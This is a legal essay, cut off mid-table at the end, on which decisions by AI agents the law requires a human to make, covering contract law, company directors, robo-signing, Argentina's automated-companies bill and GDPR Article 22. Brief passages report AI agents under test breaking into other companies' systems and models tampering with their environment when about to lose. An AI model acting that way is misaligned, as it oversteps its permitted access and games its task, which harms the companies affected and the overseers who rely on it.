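# Which decisions by AI agents should legally require a natural person

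## What is a decision point in an AI agent's workflow, and what can the law ask of a person there?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions through software tools, with little or no instruction between them. For example, an agent can read a customer's complaint, look up the order, decide the refund and pay it, whereas a chatbot can draft a refund letter for a clerk to send. In many companies, several employees used to handle these steps, and any of them might have noticed a mistake, asked a question or refused to go on. The law seldom required those employees, who were there because nothing else could do the work. As agents take over this work, legislators and courts have to decide where a natural person (a human being, as opposed to a legal person such as a company) must still take part, and what that person has to do.

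A decision point is a step in a workflow where the work can go one of several ways, and the way it goes has effects outside the system. Sending a refusal is a decision point, while opening a file is not.

### A loan from application to payout

A hypothetical consumer lender uses an AI agent that can handle a loan application from start to finish within minutes. An applicant asks for $15,000 to replace the van she works from. The agent collects her payslips and bank statements, scores her, and either refuses her or makes an offer. If she accepts, it issues the contract and pays out the money.

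| Step | What the agent settles | What the lender can still undo afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting documents | Which papers to ask for, and whether to accept them as genuine | Nearly everything; it can ask again |
| Scoring | Which facts count, and what number they produce | The number, at almost no cost, until a later step relies on it |
| Refusing or offering | Whether she gets credit, how much and at what rate | A refusal, by reopening the file; an offer, usually, until she accepts it |
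| Issuing the contract | That the lender owes her the loan, and on what terms | Only what she agrees to change, or what a legal ground such as mistake allows |
| Paying out | That the money leaves, and for which account | Very little; it has to recover the money from whoever received it |

Whether a decision is reversible depends on whose loss one counts. For the lender, each step is harder to reverse than the one before, and an error is worst at payout. The lender can reverse a refusal at almost no cost, but by the time it does, the applicant may have lost the van or borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate.

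Credit scores are hard to classify. If the agent refuses everyone who scores below 600, the score determines the refusal, and an employee who only reads the refusal letters comes too late. On a strict reading, though, the score is not a decision point, because a number on the lender's server changes nothing outside it. The EU's Court of Justice has held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision (Baum and Laux, 2026, *Constitutive vs. Corrective*).

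### What the agent may do when no rule requires a person

Under general contract law, the agent can take all five steps alone. The main text in the United States is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute. Forty-nine states and the District of Columbia have enacted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*; New York has its own law. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means used "independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records ...", wholly or partly, "without review or action by an individual". The definition dates from the time of online bookshops and automatic stock orders, but it is broad enough to cover the lender's agent.

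Under section 14 of the act, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". An electronic agent can also form one with an individual, for instance when she does something she is free to refuse and knows will complete the deal. Our applicant's click on "accept" fits that description. The drafters responded to the objection that a machine cannot intend anything by writing in their official comment that the intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". So neither the lender nor the applicant can escape the loan merely because no employee saw the file.

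The act does give individuals a narrow right to undo their own mistakes. Suppose a borrower types $51,000 instead of $15,000 and the lender's agent gives her no chance to correct it. She can avoid the result if she promptly tells the lender, takes reasonable steps to return the money and has not benefited from it, so she loses the right once she spends the money on a van. The right also doesn't apply if the agent gives her a confirmation screen, and the drafters hoped the rule would push companies to build such screens. Companies cannot remove the right through their terms of service, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* points out. But the right does not cover the agent's mistakes. If the agent offers her 1.2% where the lender's rate table had 12%, the act leaves the outcome to the contract and other law, including the law of mistake.

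Courts must still decide whose act it is when an agent acts. Under section 9 an electronic record is attributed to a person "if it was the act of the person". Under the comment, this includes the acts of the person's electronic agent, which is treated as a tool. The rule works well for the drafters' own example, a computer that orders goods when stock figures fall within set parameters, but less well for software that does something nobody programmed or asked for. The drafters anticipated that electronic agents might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and wrote that courts could then construe the definition accordingly. The federal E-SIGN Act, a parallel statute from 2000, leaves a similar gap. It protects a contract made through an electronic agent only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", and the law firm Baker McKenzie reads this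 as leaving courts room to decide when an action is attributable.

Proskauer gives examples of the cases to come. In one, a user asks for running shoes under $100 and the tool buys a pair for £250. In another, a developer builds a shopping tool that favours the developer's commercial partners, so the developer's intention in programming the tool no longer matches the user's intention in using it. A similar problem arises in the loan example if the lender caps loans at $20,000 and the agent signs one for $60,000.

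Some legislatures have already decided when people are bound by what their electronic agents do. For leases of goods, the Connecticut General Statutes' *Contract formation; electronic agents* binds whoever uses the agent, even if no person reviewed what it did. For contracts about software and data, the Code of Virginia's *Offer and acceptance; electronic agents* lets a court grant relief where the agents' operations resulted from fraud or electronic mistake. UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, a United Nations text of December 2024 that countries may adopt, comes close to the Connecticut rule. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, it attributes the action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome alone is no excuse. Under an optional article, however, the other party may not rely on an action that the user could not reasonably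 have expected, if that party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. That article might well cover an applicant who gets $60,000 at 1.2% from a lender that advertises a $20,000 limit.

In August 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit found "little to no existing caselaw" on how to allocate responsibility for AI agents, the law firm ZwillGen reports. The case involved a shopping agent, made by the AI company Perplexity, that entered customers' Amazon accounts at their request. The panel held that it was the user who "accessed" Amazon's computers, and called the agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes" (quoted by the law firm Ballard Spahr, 2026). The holding depended partly on how the agent worked. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that Perplexity's servers never communicated directly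 with Amazon's, because everything passed through the customer's own machine, and that a more autonomous agent might lead to a different result. The ruling concerned a preliminary injunction under anti-hacking statutes and left contract and tort claims open.

The word "agent" causes confusion here because in the law of agency it means a person who consents to act for another, under that other's control, and who can be liable for losses. Deborah DeMott, who was sole Reporter for the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, argues that AI agents do not fit this definition and are instruments that their users deploy. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, agrees with her on that but disagrees about the usefulness of apparent authority, a doctrine under which a principal answers for an agent that it has led others to think authorised. DeMott thinks courts could borrow the doctrine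 for AI agents. Mik replies that a customer on a website may not see two parties at all, and that if the software is a tool, its user is liable without the doctrine. Mik's argument seems stronger in the lender's case, because an offer made by the lender's AI agent is the lender's own offer.

None of this requires a human being to take part in the decision. The word "person" in the American act includes corporations, so a decision can be attributed to the lender as a company, and the applicant can sue it, even if no employee made the decision or looked at her file. A recent California statute, described by Baker McKenzie, strengthens liability without changing that. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

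### What the law can ask of a person

Rules that depart from this default vary widely in what they require. The strictest ordinary form is prior approval, where an action may not take effect until a person has agreed to it. For example, an agent may draft a letter refusing a loan, but the letter is not sent until a loan officer releases it. Baum and Laux call this a gate, meaning that the process yields no decision without the human contribution.

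A legislator can also require approval by two people, known as the four-eyes rule. The lender's agent might need one officer's approval to pay out a loan of up to $10,000 and a second officer's approval for anything larger. The second approval adds most when that officer reviews the file independently rather than relying on the first officer's decision.

With a power to stop, the officer watches the agent run and can halt or override it, but the loans go out unless she does. Baum and Laux call this a switch and insist that it differs in kind from a gate. While the officer is at lunch, a lender that requires her prior approval pays no loans, whereas one that gives her only a power to stop pays them all. The power is also worthless if the agent moves faster than she can react. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's emergency braking, which is over before any driver could intervene. The officer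 has time to use her power if the lender holds payouts for a nightly batch, but if it pays within seconds, she can only find out afterwards.

Review on request happens after the decision, when a refused applicant asks and a person reconsiders her case. It takes far less work than checking every file, but it covers only applicants who know they can ask and have a reason to. An applicant who was mistakenly lent too much, for example, is unlikely to complain.

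Finally, the law can demand a named answerable person, who can be sued, fined, disqualified or prosecuted for the decision. The lender might have to register its head of credit as responsible for everything the agent does, even if she never looks at an application. This requirement applies to the organisation, and it can be met even when no human takes part in the workflow.

One officer can combine these forms. She can act as a gate for payouts and a switch for refusals, and she may also set in advance the limits within which the agent acts alone. Lawyers would call these limits the agent's mandate.

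### What the person is for

Legislators who require a person rarely say why, and the requirement can serve at least four purposes. One is to catch errors, such as an agent reading a monthly salary as a yearly one. This is probably the weakest reason to require a human, since a second program might also catch the error and people who approve one correct file after another tend to stop checking.

Another purpose is to decide what the rules do not settle. Our applicant scores 580 against a cut-off of 600 because she was ill for four months last year, and she has since gone back to full-time work. There is no error to find, but someone has to decide whether the illness should count, much as the judge in one of Baum and Laux's examples weighs a computed risk score against what she knows of the case before granting parole. An officer who may only confirm that the agent applied the cut-off correctly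 can catch errors but cannot exercise this kind of judgement.

A requirement may also exist to give the person affected a hearing, where she can explain herself to someone who can change the outcome and who owes her an answer. That can matter to her even if the answer is still no. Prior approval doesn't give her a hearing if the officer never speaks to her. Review on request does, though it misses every mistake in the borrower's favour. An officer with the power to stop the agent may see on a dashboard that refusals have tripled since noon and halt it, which protects hundreds of applicants without giving any of them a hearing.

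Baum and Laux conclude from this that an officer who must click on every file but does so without thinking is not an overseer, and that a well-prepared colleague with only a stop button may protect people better. They are surely right about catching errors, but the conclusion does not follow for judgement in individual cases, to which a stop button contributes very little.

The last purpose is to supply someone who can be punished. A company can pay a fine but cannot go to prison, and many offences require intent. In July 2026 it emerged that AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' systems. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports that prosecutions under the federal hacking statute looked unlikely, partly because the statute requires intentional access and no human had decided to break in. Requiring the loan officer's prior approval would supply a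 human decision, since she knows what she signs, or at least had the chance to. It may do so even where she catches no errors, in which case she mainly takes the blame for a decision the agent had already made. Naming the head of credit as answerable is not enough by itself. If she never knew of the unlawful loan, she did not intend it, so a statute meant to reach her has to give her a duty of her own, such as supervising the agent, and make breaching that duty the offence.

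## Why must companies have human directors and signatories, and what does their signature secure?

Company law has long given individuals duties of this kind. Directors owe their company care and loyalty, and a court can make them pay for its losses, bar them from running companies or, for some offences, send them to prison. Many of these penalties work only on a human being, and the main company statutes require at least one human director.

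| Statute | Which directors must be natural persons | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware General Corporation Law, section 141(b) | All of them | A board of one is enough |
| UK Companies Act 2006, section 155 | At least one | The others may be companies |
| German Stock Corporation Act (Aktiengesetz), section 76(3) | Every member of the management board | Full legal capacity, and no conviction in the past five years for certain insolvency, accounting and fraud offences |
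| India's Companies Act 2013, section 149 | All of them | At least one must spend 182 days a year in India |

The British rule is the weakest of the four. Parliament voted in 2015 to require every director to be a natural person, with exceptions, but a decade later ministers had still not brought the provision into force. France allows a company to sit on another company's board if it names a permanent human representative, who carries the same civil and criminal liability as an individual director.

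According to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, English directors risk prosecution, disqualification for up to 15 years, and personal liability for wrongful trading, which means letting a company keep trading when they should have known it could not avoid insolvency. A company serving as director could also pay damages, but its owners could wind it up and register another the next day.

None of these statutes requires a director to make any particular decision. Under Delaware's statute, a corporation's business is managed "by or under the direction of" its board, so the directors of the consumer lender in our example may never see an application for a van loan.

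### Signatures and seals

Rules on signing documents involve a human more directly in individual transactions, but they cover few transactions. Under section 44 of the UK act, a company can execute a document by applying its seal or by having two authorised signatories (directors or the company secretary), or one director before a witness, sign it. If a firm holds one of these offices, an individual has to sign for it. These formalities matter mostly for deeds, such as the transfer of a building. Section 43 lets anyone with the company's authority make an ordinary contract, so the lender needs a director's signature to sell its head office but not to lend $15,000.

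The witness to a deed confirms only that she saw the director sign, not that he read it. A buyer who pays in good faith may rely on a document that appears to carry the right signatures, even if something went wrong inside the company. Section 44 therefore mainly protects the other party, who knows that the company is committed and needn't investigate how the decision was made.

Under the EU's 2014 eIDAS regulation, which governs electronic identification, only a natural person can create an electronic signature. A legal person, such as a company, creates an electronic seal instead. A qualified signature, the most secure grade, has the same legal effect as a handwritten one, whereas a qualified seal creates a presumption that the document came from the company and that nobody has altered it since. An advanced or qualified signature also requires a signing key that the signatory can keep under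 her sole control, but the key for a seal need only be under the company's control.

An AI agent can therefore seal ten thousand loan contracts overnight and give every borrower good evidence of where the contract came from. If the lender instead lets the agent use a loan officer's personal signing key, it undermines the sole control on which the officer's signature depends, and the contracts carry the name of someone who took no part in signing them. Using a seal is more honest when the law only needs to establish a document's origin.

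### What directors may hand over, and whether software can take it

Directors may delegate most of a company's work, but they must keep supervising it. The leading English case followed the 1995 collapse of Barings, a bank that failed after a single trader in Singapore lost more than £800 million. The High Court disqualified former directors who had not understood how a supposedly low-risk business was earning such large profits. It held that directors may trust competent subordinates to a reasonable extent, but must know enough about the business to supervise them. A director who could not explain why the lender's agent had suddenly become so profitable would be in much the same position as the Barings directors.

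The model articles that serve as the default constitution of a British private company let directors delegate their powers to a "person or committee", and an AI agent is neither. But the board can still use an agent as a tool. It can adopt a lending policy and have the agent apply it, though the board remains responsible for how the company carries out the policy. In German law, what the board may leave to software depends on the importance of the decision. The management board must lead the company "under its own responsibility", and most German commentators conclude that software may prepare and execute the board's core decisions but not make them.

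Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees, or outside experts whom the company chose with care. An AI system is none of these, so directors are probably better protected when an officer has checked an AI agent's forecast and presents it as her own.

Directors in Delaware also face less personal liability than their duties suggest. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the state's supreme court held directors personally liable for approving the sale of their company after a twenty-minute oral presentation, without seeing the merger agreement. The following year the legislature allowed companies to exempt directors from damages for mere carelessness, and most large companies did. For failures of oversight, directors are liable only if they never set up a reporting system or consciously ignored its reports. If the lender's board receives a monthly report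 on the agent's errors and discusses it in good faith, its members are fairly safe from liability even when the agent has wrongly refused thousands of people.

### Did personal certification change what executives do?

After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 to make executives more accountable for the reports they sign. Section 302 requires the chief executive and the finance chief to sign a certificate with every annual and quarterly report, stating that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that the accounts fairly present the company's position. They also take responsibility for the internal controls behind the figures and confirm that they have told the auditors about any fraud by managers. Under Section 906, an executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to ten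 years in prison, or up to twenty if she does so wilfully.

A chief executive cannot check every invoice in a multinational's accounts, but she can find out whether the system that produces those accounts works. Many companies responded to the act by having lower-level managers sign their own certificates before the chief executive signed hers.

The evidence on whether this made accounts more honest is mixed. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) measured two ways of making a company's profits look better. Adjusting accounting estimates, for instance by assuming that more customers will pay their bills, had grown steadily since 1987 and fell after the act. Changing the business itself, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to pull sales into the current quarter, increased. Executives seem to have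 shifted from methods their certificate covered to methods it didn't. Congress also tightened the rules on auditors and audit committees in the same act, so neither change can be attributed to certification alone.

Investors responded only weakly to certification. In the summer of 2002 the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to certify their recent accounts under oath. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found that the market barely reacted. Hirtle (2006) studied only bank holding companies and found that their shares rose when the chief executive certified, perhaps because outsiders find a bank's accounts especially hard to judge.

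The first major prosecution also failed. Prosecutors charged Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, with false certification and other crimes over a fraud of about $2.7 billion. All five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty, but Scrushy said they had deceived him, and in June 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count. A penalty for *knowingly* signing something false is hard to enforce against a person at the top of a long chain of subordinates, and it would be no easier if the subordinates were AI agents.

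### Robo-signing

The law at issue in the American foreclosure scandal of 2010 was stricter, since it required a human signature on each case. In roughly half the states, a lender has to go to court to foreclose on a home. It usually proves the debt with an affidavit, a sworn statement by someone with personal knowledge of the borrower's records. When defaults soared after 2007, mortgage companies needed huge numbers of affidavits and set up small teams to sign them.

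Jeffrey Stephan, who led such a team at GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, or roughly one a minute in a full-time job. He swore that he had knowledge of the files but did not read most of what he signed, and the notary who certified that he had sworn in her presence was not in the room. Beth Cottrell of JPMorgan Chase testified that she and seven other managers together signed about 18,000 documents a month. Erica Johnson-Seck of OneWest Bank said she signed about 750 a week, spending no more than 30 seconds on each.

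Federal regulators then examined about 2,800 foreclosure files from 14 mortgage servicers. The borrowers in the sample were seriously behind on their payments, which supported the banks' defence that the debts were real. But the regulators also found a small number of foreclosures that should not have gone ahead, and that a signer who read the file could have stopped. In some of these, the borrower was in bankruptcy proceedings or had qualified for a trial reduction in payments.

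In February 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers settled with the federal government and 49 states for $25 billion, most of it in relief for borrowers. The settlement also required them to ensure that people who signed affidavits had reviewed the records. Lorraine Brown, who ran the document company DocX, was sentenced to five years in prison for a scheme in which staff signed other people's names on more than a million documents.

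These signatures gave defence lawyers somebody to question, even though they were worthless as a check on the facts. Much of the scandal came out because Thomas Cox, a retired lawyer volunteering for a homeowner in Maine, questioned Stephan under oath about what he did before he signed. If GMAC had merely sealed the documents as a company, Cox would first have had to find out who was responsible.

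AI agents make this problem worse because they can prepare 10,000 loan refusals at almost no cost, whereas Stephan's employer had to pay people to prepare the files. If the law requires an officer to sign each refusal without specifying how long she must spend or what she must look at, her employer has every reason to hire one person who will sign them all as Stephan did and can also be blamed for them.

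### Should an AI system be allowed on the board?

If human directors often approve what others have prepared, an AI system could arguably serve beside them. In *Beyond Human Oversight*, Daeenabi (2025) argues that American companies should be allowed to appoint AI systems and other companies as directors. He contends that AI directors can do some things better than humans, that the usual justifications for requiring directors to be natural persons fail, and that letting companies choose fits American ideals such as freedom of contract. In *Codifying Command*, Kelley (2026) proposes a mixed board on which an AI system has full decision-making authority alongside human members.

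Kelley also describes ways to approximate this under current law: a power of attorney, a legal entity that serves as a wrapper for the AI, or bylaws that delegate decisions to it. Delaware corporate law limits these routes. Its courts do not let directors vote by proxy, so a director cannot give the AI her vote, and section 141(b) excludes both the software and a wrapper company from the board. A limited liability company offers more flexibility because Delaware's separate statute for that form does not require managers to be natural persons.

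Companies have already given AI systems informal roles on their boards. In 2014 a Hong Kong venture fund announced that it had given a program called VITAL a board seat, and its managing partner said the fund would make no investment without the program's approval. This is the reverse of requiring a person to approve a machine's decisions. More recently, International Holding Company of Abu Dhabi appointed a system called Aiden Insight as a non-voting board observer.

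The Indian lawyer Jenil Jain recounts both cases in Bar and Bench's *Can Indian company law accommodate AI directors?* and rejects AI directors. He argues that good faith is a state of actual honesty, and that a system with no interests of its own can't avoid a conflict between its interests and the company's. Indian criminal law attributes to a company the intentions of the people who direct it, so a board of machines would leave no intention to attribute. He adds that Indian law can already hold people liable for following an AI system, because its definition of an officer in default includes anyone on whose advice or instructions the board is accustomed to act. If a board habitually follows an AI system, Jain places that liability on whoever configured or deployed it, or habitually deferred to it.

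Jain's argument is strong against a board made up entirely of AIs. It is weaker against Kelley's mixed board, where a court could still hold the human members to account. If four humans vote to pay an unlawful dividend, four vote against and the AI breaks the tie, there are still four people to sue. But a director who is convinced by an AI's advice can already adopt it as her own and answer for it, so giving the AI a vote changes the outcome only when too few directors are willing to do that. Kelley and Daeenabi would need to show that companies are better run in those cases.

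Jain would rather give AI systems formal observer status, with a named human director accountable for each. Directors who rely on such a system would have to show that they understand its limits and how it can fail.

### Argentina's bill on automated companies

On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government went much further than a mixed board by sending Congress a bill to replace the 1972 companies law. According to *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, by the Buenos Aires law firm Marval, the bill would let a company do business through algorithms or AI agents, without any employees, if it included the word "Automated" in its name. The bill would also create a type of company based on the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), in which members hold digital tokens and code on a blockchain carries out decisions. President Javier Milei promoted the plan in the *Financial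 Times* as a home for "non-human corporations" that could operate without human shareholders.

The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) lists the people the bill still requires for a DAO. A human legal representative must sign whatever requires a person's signature, a promoter has unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation, and a compliance officer is required wherever money-laundering rules apply. Article 260 of the bill also allows only humans on the DAO's management body, and the company must enter their names in the public register.

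These people are liable for less than their titles suggest. The promoter's liability to outsiders ends once the company is properly registered. Administrators are liable for deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of their powers, and breaches of the law or the company's own rules. When the code itself causes harm, the company must pay for it from its own assets. For example, if a DAO's lending code overcharges ten thousand borrowers through an error that no administrator caused or could be blamed for, the borrowers can recover only what the company owns, which may be very little.

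The original text was looser for ordinary companies that automate their business. It let AI systems make administrative decisions without specifying that a human had to be responsible, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026). The outlet describes the DAO form the same way, which is hard to reconcile with article 260.

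Milei defended the bill by pointing to a gap in existing law. He cited a 2023 ruling in which a federal court in California found that a DAO could count as a general partnership, so its members lost limited liability (summarised in PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*). He also argued that AI-run businesses will appear whether or not the law recognises them, and that recognition would let the authorities monitor, fine or dissolve them.

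The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied in the same newspaper that legal personhood would give AI agents "a master key" to financial, economic and political systems (Buenos Aires Times, *Milei defends unregulated AI push after warning from historian Yuval Noah Harari*, 2026). His central objection was that an AI system, unlike a human executive, does not fear prison. Milei had compared his plan to the Dutch East India Company, and Harari reminded him that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire.

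Milei answered that nobody can jail an ordinary corporation either. Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework* quotes him as saying that bankruptcy, confiscation or liquidation could deter an AI agent if it "values its own survival, continuity, or resources". He suggested that such an agent might be more cautious than a human manager, because it could calculate the consequences of its actions more precisely.

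Milei's argument depends mostly on that "if", and he gave little reason to accept it. A fine deters an ordinary corporation because its shareholders lose money and its managers may lose their jobs. If a company has no human shareholders or managers, a fine deters only an agent that cares about the company's money, and even that agent might evade the law rather than obey it. Harari pointed to experiments by Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, in which AI models that were about to lose a competitive task tampered with the environment. Milei was more persuasive in arguing that the authorities can seize the assets of a registered company more easily than those of an unregistered one, but a law can require both registration and human responsibility.

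Federico Sturzenegger, the minister of deregulation and the bill's main sponsor in the cabinet, defended it before a Senate committee on 24 June. He saw no reason to think that such companies would be less safe than others (Ybarra, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*, 2026). Even if he is right about how often they would cause harm, an injured person would still need to know whom to hold responsible. Daniel Bensusán, the committee's vice-chair, made this objection in August (La Arena, *Bensusán cuestionó sociedades de IA*, 2026).

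Company lawyers disagreed about the wider reform too. Senado de la Nación's *CON ABOGADOS Y EMPRENDEDORES, CONTINUÓ EL TRATAMIENTO SOBRE LA LEY GENERAL* records that at a hearing on 11 August, Ricardo Nissen said the bill served only to free business owners from liability. The technology entrepreneur Sebastián Heredia Querro answered such criticism by saying that founders leave Argentina because the laws of places like Delaware are closer to commercial life. Delaware requires every director to be human, however, so it is an awkward example for an automated company.

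On 19 August the government gave way, and Patricia Bullrich, who leads its bloc in the Senate, announced that automated companies would have to have someone responsible for them. She spoke of "physical" people and concrete human control, but she also said the management body should include at least one *legal* person competent to control automated systems. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) likewise reports that the responsible person could be either natural or legal. On 20 August the bill was still in committee, the wording of the change was not yet final, and the full Senate was not due to vote before the second week of September.

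If the controller can be a legal person rather than a human, an automated company could appoint another company, which might also be automated. Argentina's existing law prevents this by accepting companies as members of other companies only where humans represent them, as El Cronista explains. Unless the new law keeps a similar condition, an injured borrower could trace control from one company to the next without ever reaching a human.

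## When does data protection law require a person to decide, and what counts as deciding?

Company law makes human directors accountable for the lender's policies, but it doesn't require a person to look at the van buyer's file. Data protection law might, if the lender operates in the European Union. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

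The EU's data protection authorities read the wording as a ban, though it sounds like a right that people have to claim. The Court of Justice agreed with the authorities in December 2023, holding that a company can breach the ban even if nobody has objected. The lender therefore needs an exception before its agent refuses anyone. If applicants had to object first, the agent could refuse thousands of them and send a loan officer only those who objected.

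### What Article 22 covers

The GDPR does not define a decision. One of its recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without human intervention. A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights, for instance by cancelling a contract or denying a social benefit. Under the authorities' 2018 guidelines, whether effects are "similarly significant" depends on whether the decision seriously affects a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, has a lasting impact, or leads to exclusion or discrimination. Refusing our applicant the money for the van she works from easily qualifies, while choosing which advertisement to show her usually does not.

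Article 22 of the GDPR also covers favourable decisions. The 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR allowed fully automated decisions that gave people the contract they had asked for. The GDPR has no such exemption, so Article 22 applies even when the agent mistakenly lends her $60,000.

Article 22 protects only individuals, and only in decisions about them. Our applicant is covered because she works for herself. If she ran her business through a limited company and the company applied for the loan, a refusal would normally fall outside the article. Many of the most damaging mistakes an AI agent can make, such as paying the wrong supplier or deleting the lender's database, would normally fall outside it too.

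### When may an agent decide alone?

Article 22 allows a solely automated decision if it is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

The lender would probably rely on the contract exception, which requires the automated decision to be "necessary". The lender has to decide whether to lend before it signs anything, but it is not obvious that a machine has to make that decision alone. Under the authorities' guidelines, automation is not necessary if a less intrusive method would work as well. The guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need a machine to draw up a shortlist. A lender that promises money within minutes can make a similar argument, but a credit union with forty applications a week would struggle to. Consent would be no easier to rely on, because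 it has to be freely given, and an applicant who can't get a loan without ticking the box hardly has a choice.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the lender must let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision, but no employee has to open her file until she asks. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards, which Article 22 does not list. Article 22 requires a person to be involved before the decision only where no exception applies, though people often describe it simply as requiring a human in the loop.

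A stricter rule applies to sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or ethnic origin. Our applicant scored 580 against a cut-off of 600 because she was ill for four months. If the agent takes the illness into account, it is using health data, and it may decide alone only with her explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. The lender could avoid the stricter rule by having the agent ignore the illness, but the agent would then miss the best argument in her favour.

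### Which step in a chain is the decision?

The Court's 2023 ruling concerned SCHUFA, a German credit bureau that sells lenders scores estimating how likely people are to repay. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the bureau what data it held on her and how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act, and OQ took the authority to court.

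The Court of Justice held in case C-634/21 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The judges also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender made a decision, it would have to explain the score to the loan applicant, OQ, but couldn't, and the credit bureau could explain it but wouldn't have to.

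Under the ruling, credit bureaus may have to find a national law that authorises their scoring or obtain consent, because they usually have no contract with the people they score.

The Court's reasoning also affects companies that divide a decision among several AI agents. Suppose our lender uses one agent to check documents, another to score applicants and a third to write to them. The first agent marks a payslip as forged, the second gives every application with such a mark a score of zero, and the third sends the refusal. Marking the payslip as forged may then be the decision, since everything after it follows automatically. An officer's review of the scores would come too late unless she could also reconsider whether the payslip is genuine.

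More than one step can count as a decision. The Court did not set a percentage for "strongly". If officers regularly lend to people with poor scores and refuse people with good ones, the lender can argue that the score is only one piece of evidence. That argument is hard to sustain if officers follow the score 99 times in 100.

### What must the lender explain?

The right to contest a refusal is of little use to an applicant who cannot find out why the lender refused her. The Court addressed this problem in February 2025, in a case about a €10-a-month mobile phone contract (C-203/22). An Austrian phone company had turned a customer down because the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her not creditworthy enough in an automated assessment. When she asked the bureau to explain, it resisted, partly by invoking trade secrets.

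The Court held that the bureau must explain, in a form she can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every computing step would be enough. The Court suggested telling her how far different data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much of it the person may see.

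For our applicant, a useful explanation might be that she would have scored 640 with twelve months of full income. This kind of explanation may be harder to get from an agent built on a language model than from an ordinary scoring formula. The agent can write a fluent reason for any refusal, but that reason may not be what produced the result, and the Court asked for the principles the company *actually* applied.

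### Does a clerk's confirmation count as a human decision?

The lender might try to escape all these duties by having a clerk confirm every refusal, so that the decision is no longer "solely" automated. Under the authorities' guidelines, a token review is not enough. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

A clerk who may only confirm that a score of 580 is below 600 fails this test because she has no authority to lend. If the lender gives her that authority but shows her only the score, she still cannot consider the relevant data. The refusal is a human decision if she can read the bank statements, understands what the score leaves out, and can lend the money when she thinks the agent is wrong, even if she agrees with the agent most of the time.

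The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach on 4 April 2023, when it ruled on claims by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. It said that a specialist team in Kraków had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court did not, because it saw no sign that staff had spoken to the drivers and Uber had not shown what qualifications the reviewers had. The court concluded that the reviewers' involvement was little more than symbolic.

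In the Ola case, the court applied Article 22 to automatic deductions from drivers' pay and to fraud scores and earnings profiles that influenced which rides the company offered them. The scores and profiles resemble SCHUFA's score because they affected how much a driver could earn, though they were not themselves dismissals.

The Uber ruling suggests that a lender needs evidence of what its clerks do, since a court may not accept a job description as proof. Records of the files a clerk opened and the refusals she reversed would help, though a low reversal rate could mean either that she defers to the agent or that the agent is usually right.

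If an officer really makes the decision, Article 22 no longer applies to it, and the applicant loses her right to demand another person's review and the explanation that comes with automated decisions. The lender therefore has an incentive to provide just enough human involvement to avoid Article 22. The SCHUFA ruling limits this incentive, because the score may still be an automated decision if the officer relies on it heavily. The human oversight required by Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also does not depend on whether a decision is solely automated.

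### How the rule is changing

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws that would rewrite Article 22. The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, has already replaced its version of the article.

| Rule | Starting point | When a machine may decide alone |
|---|---|---|
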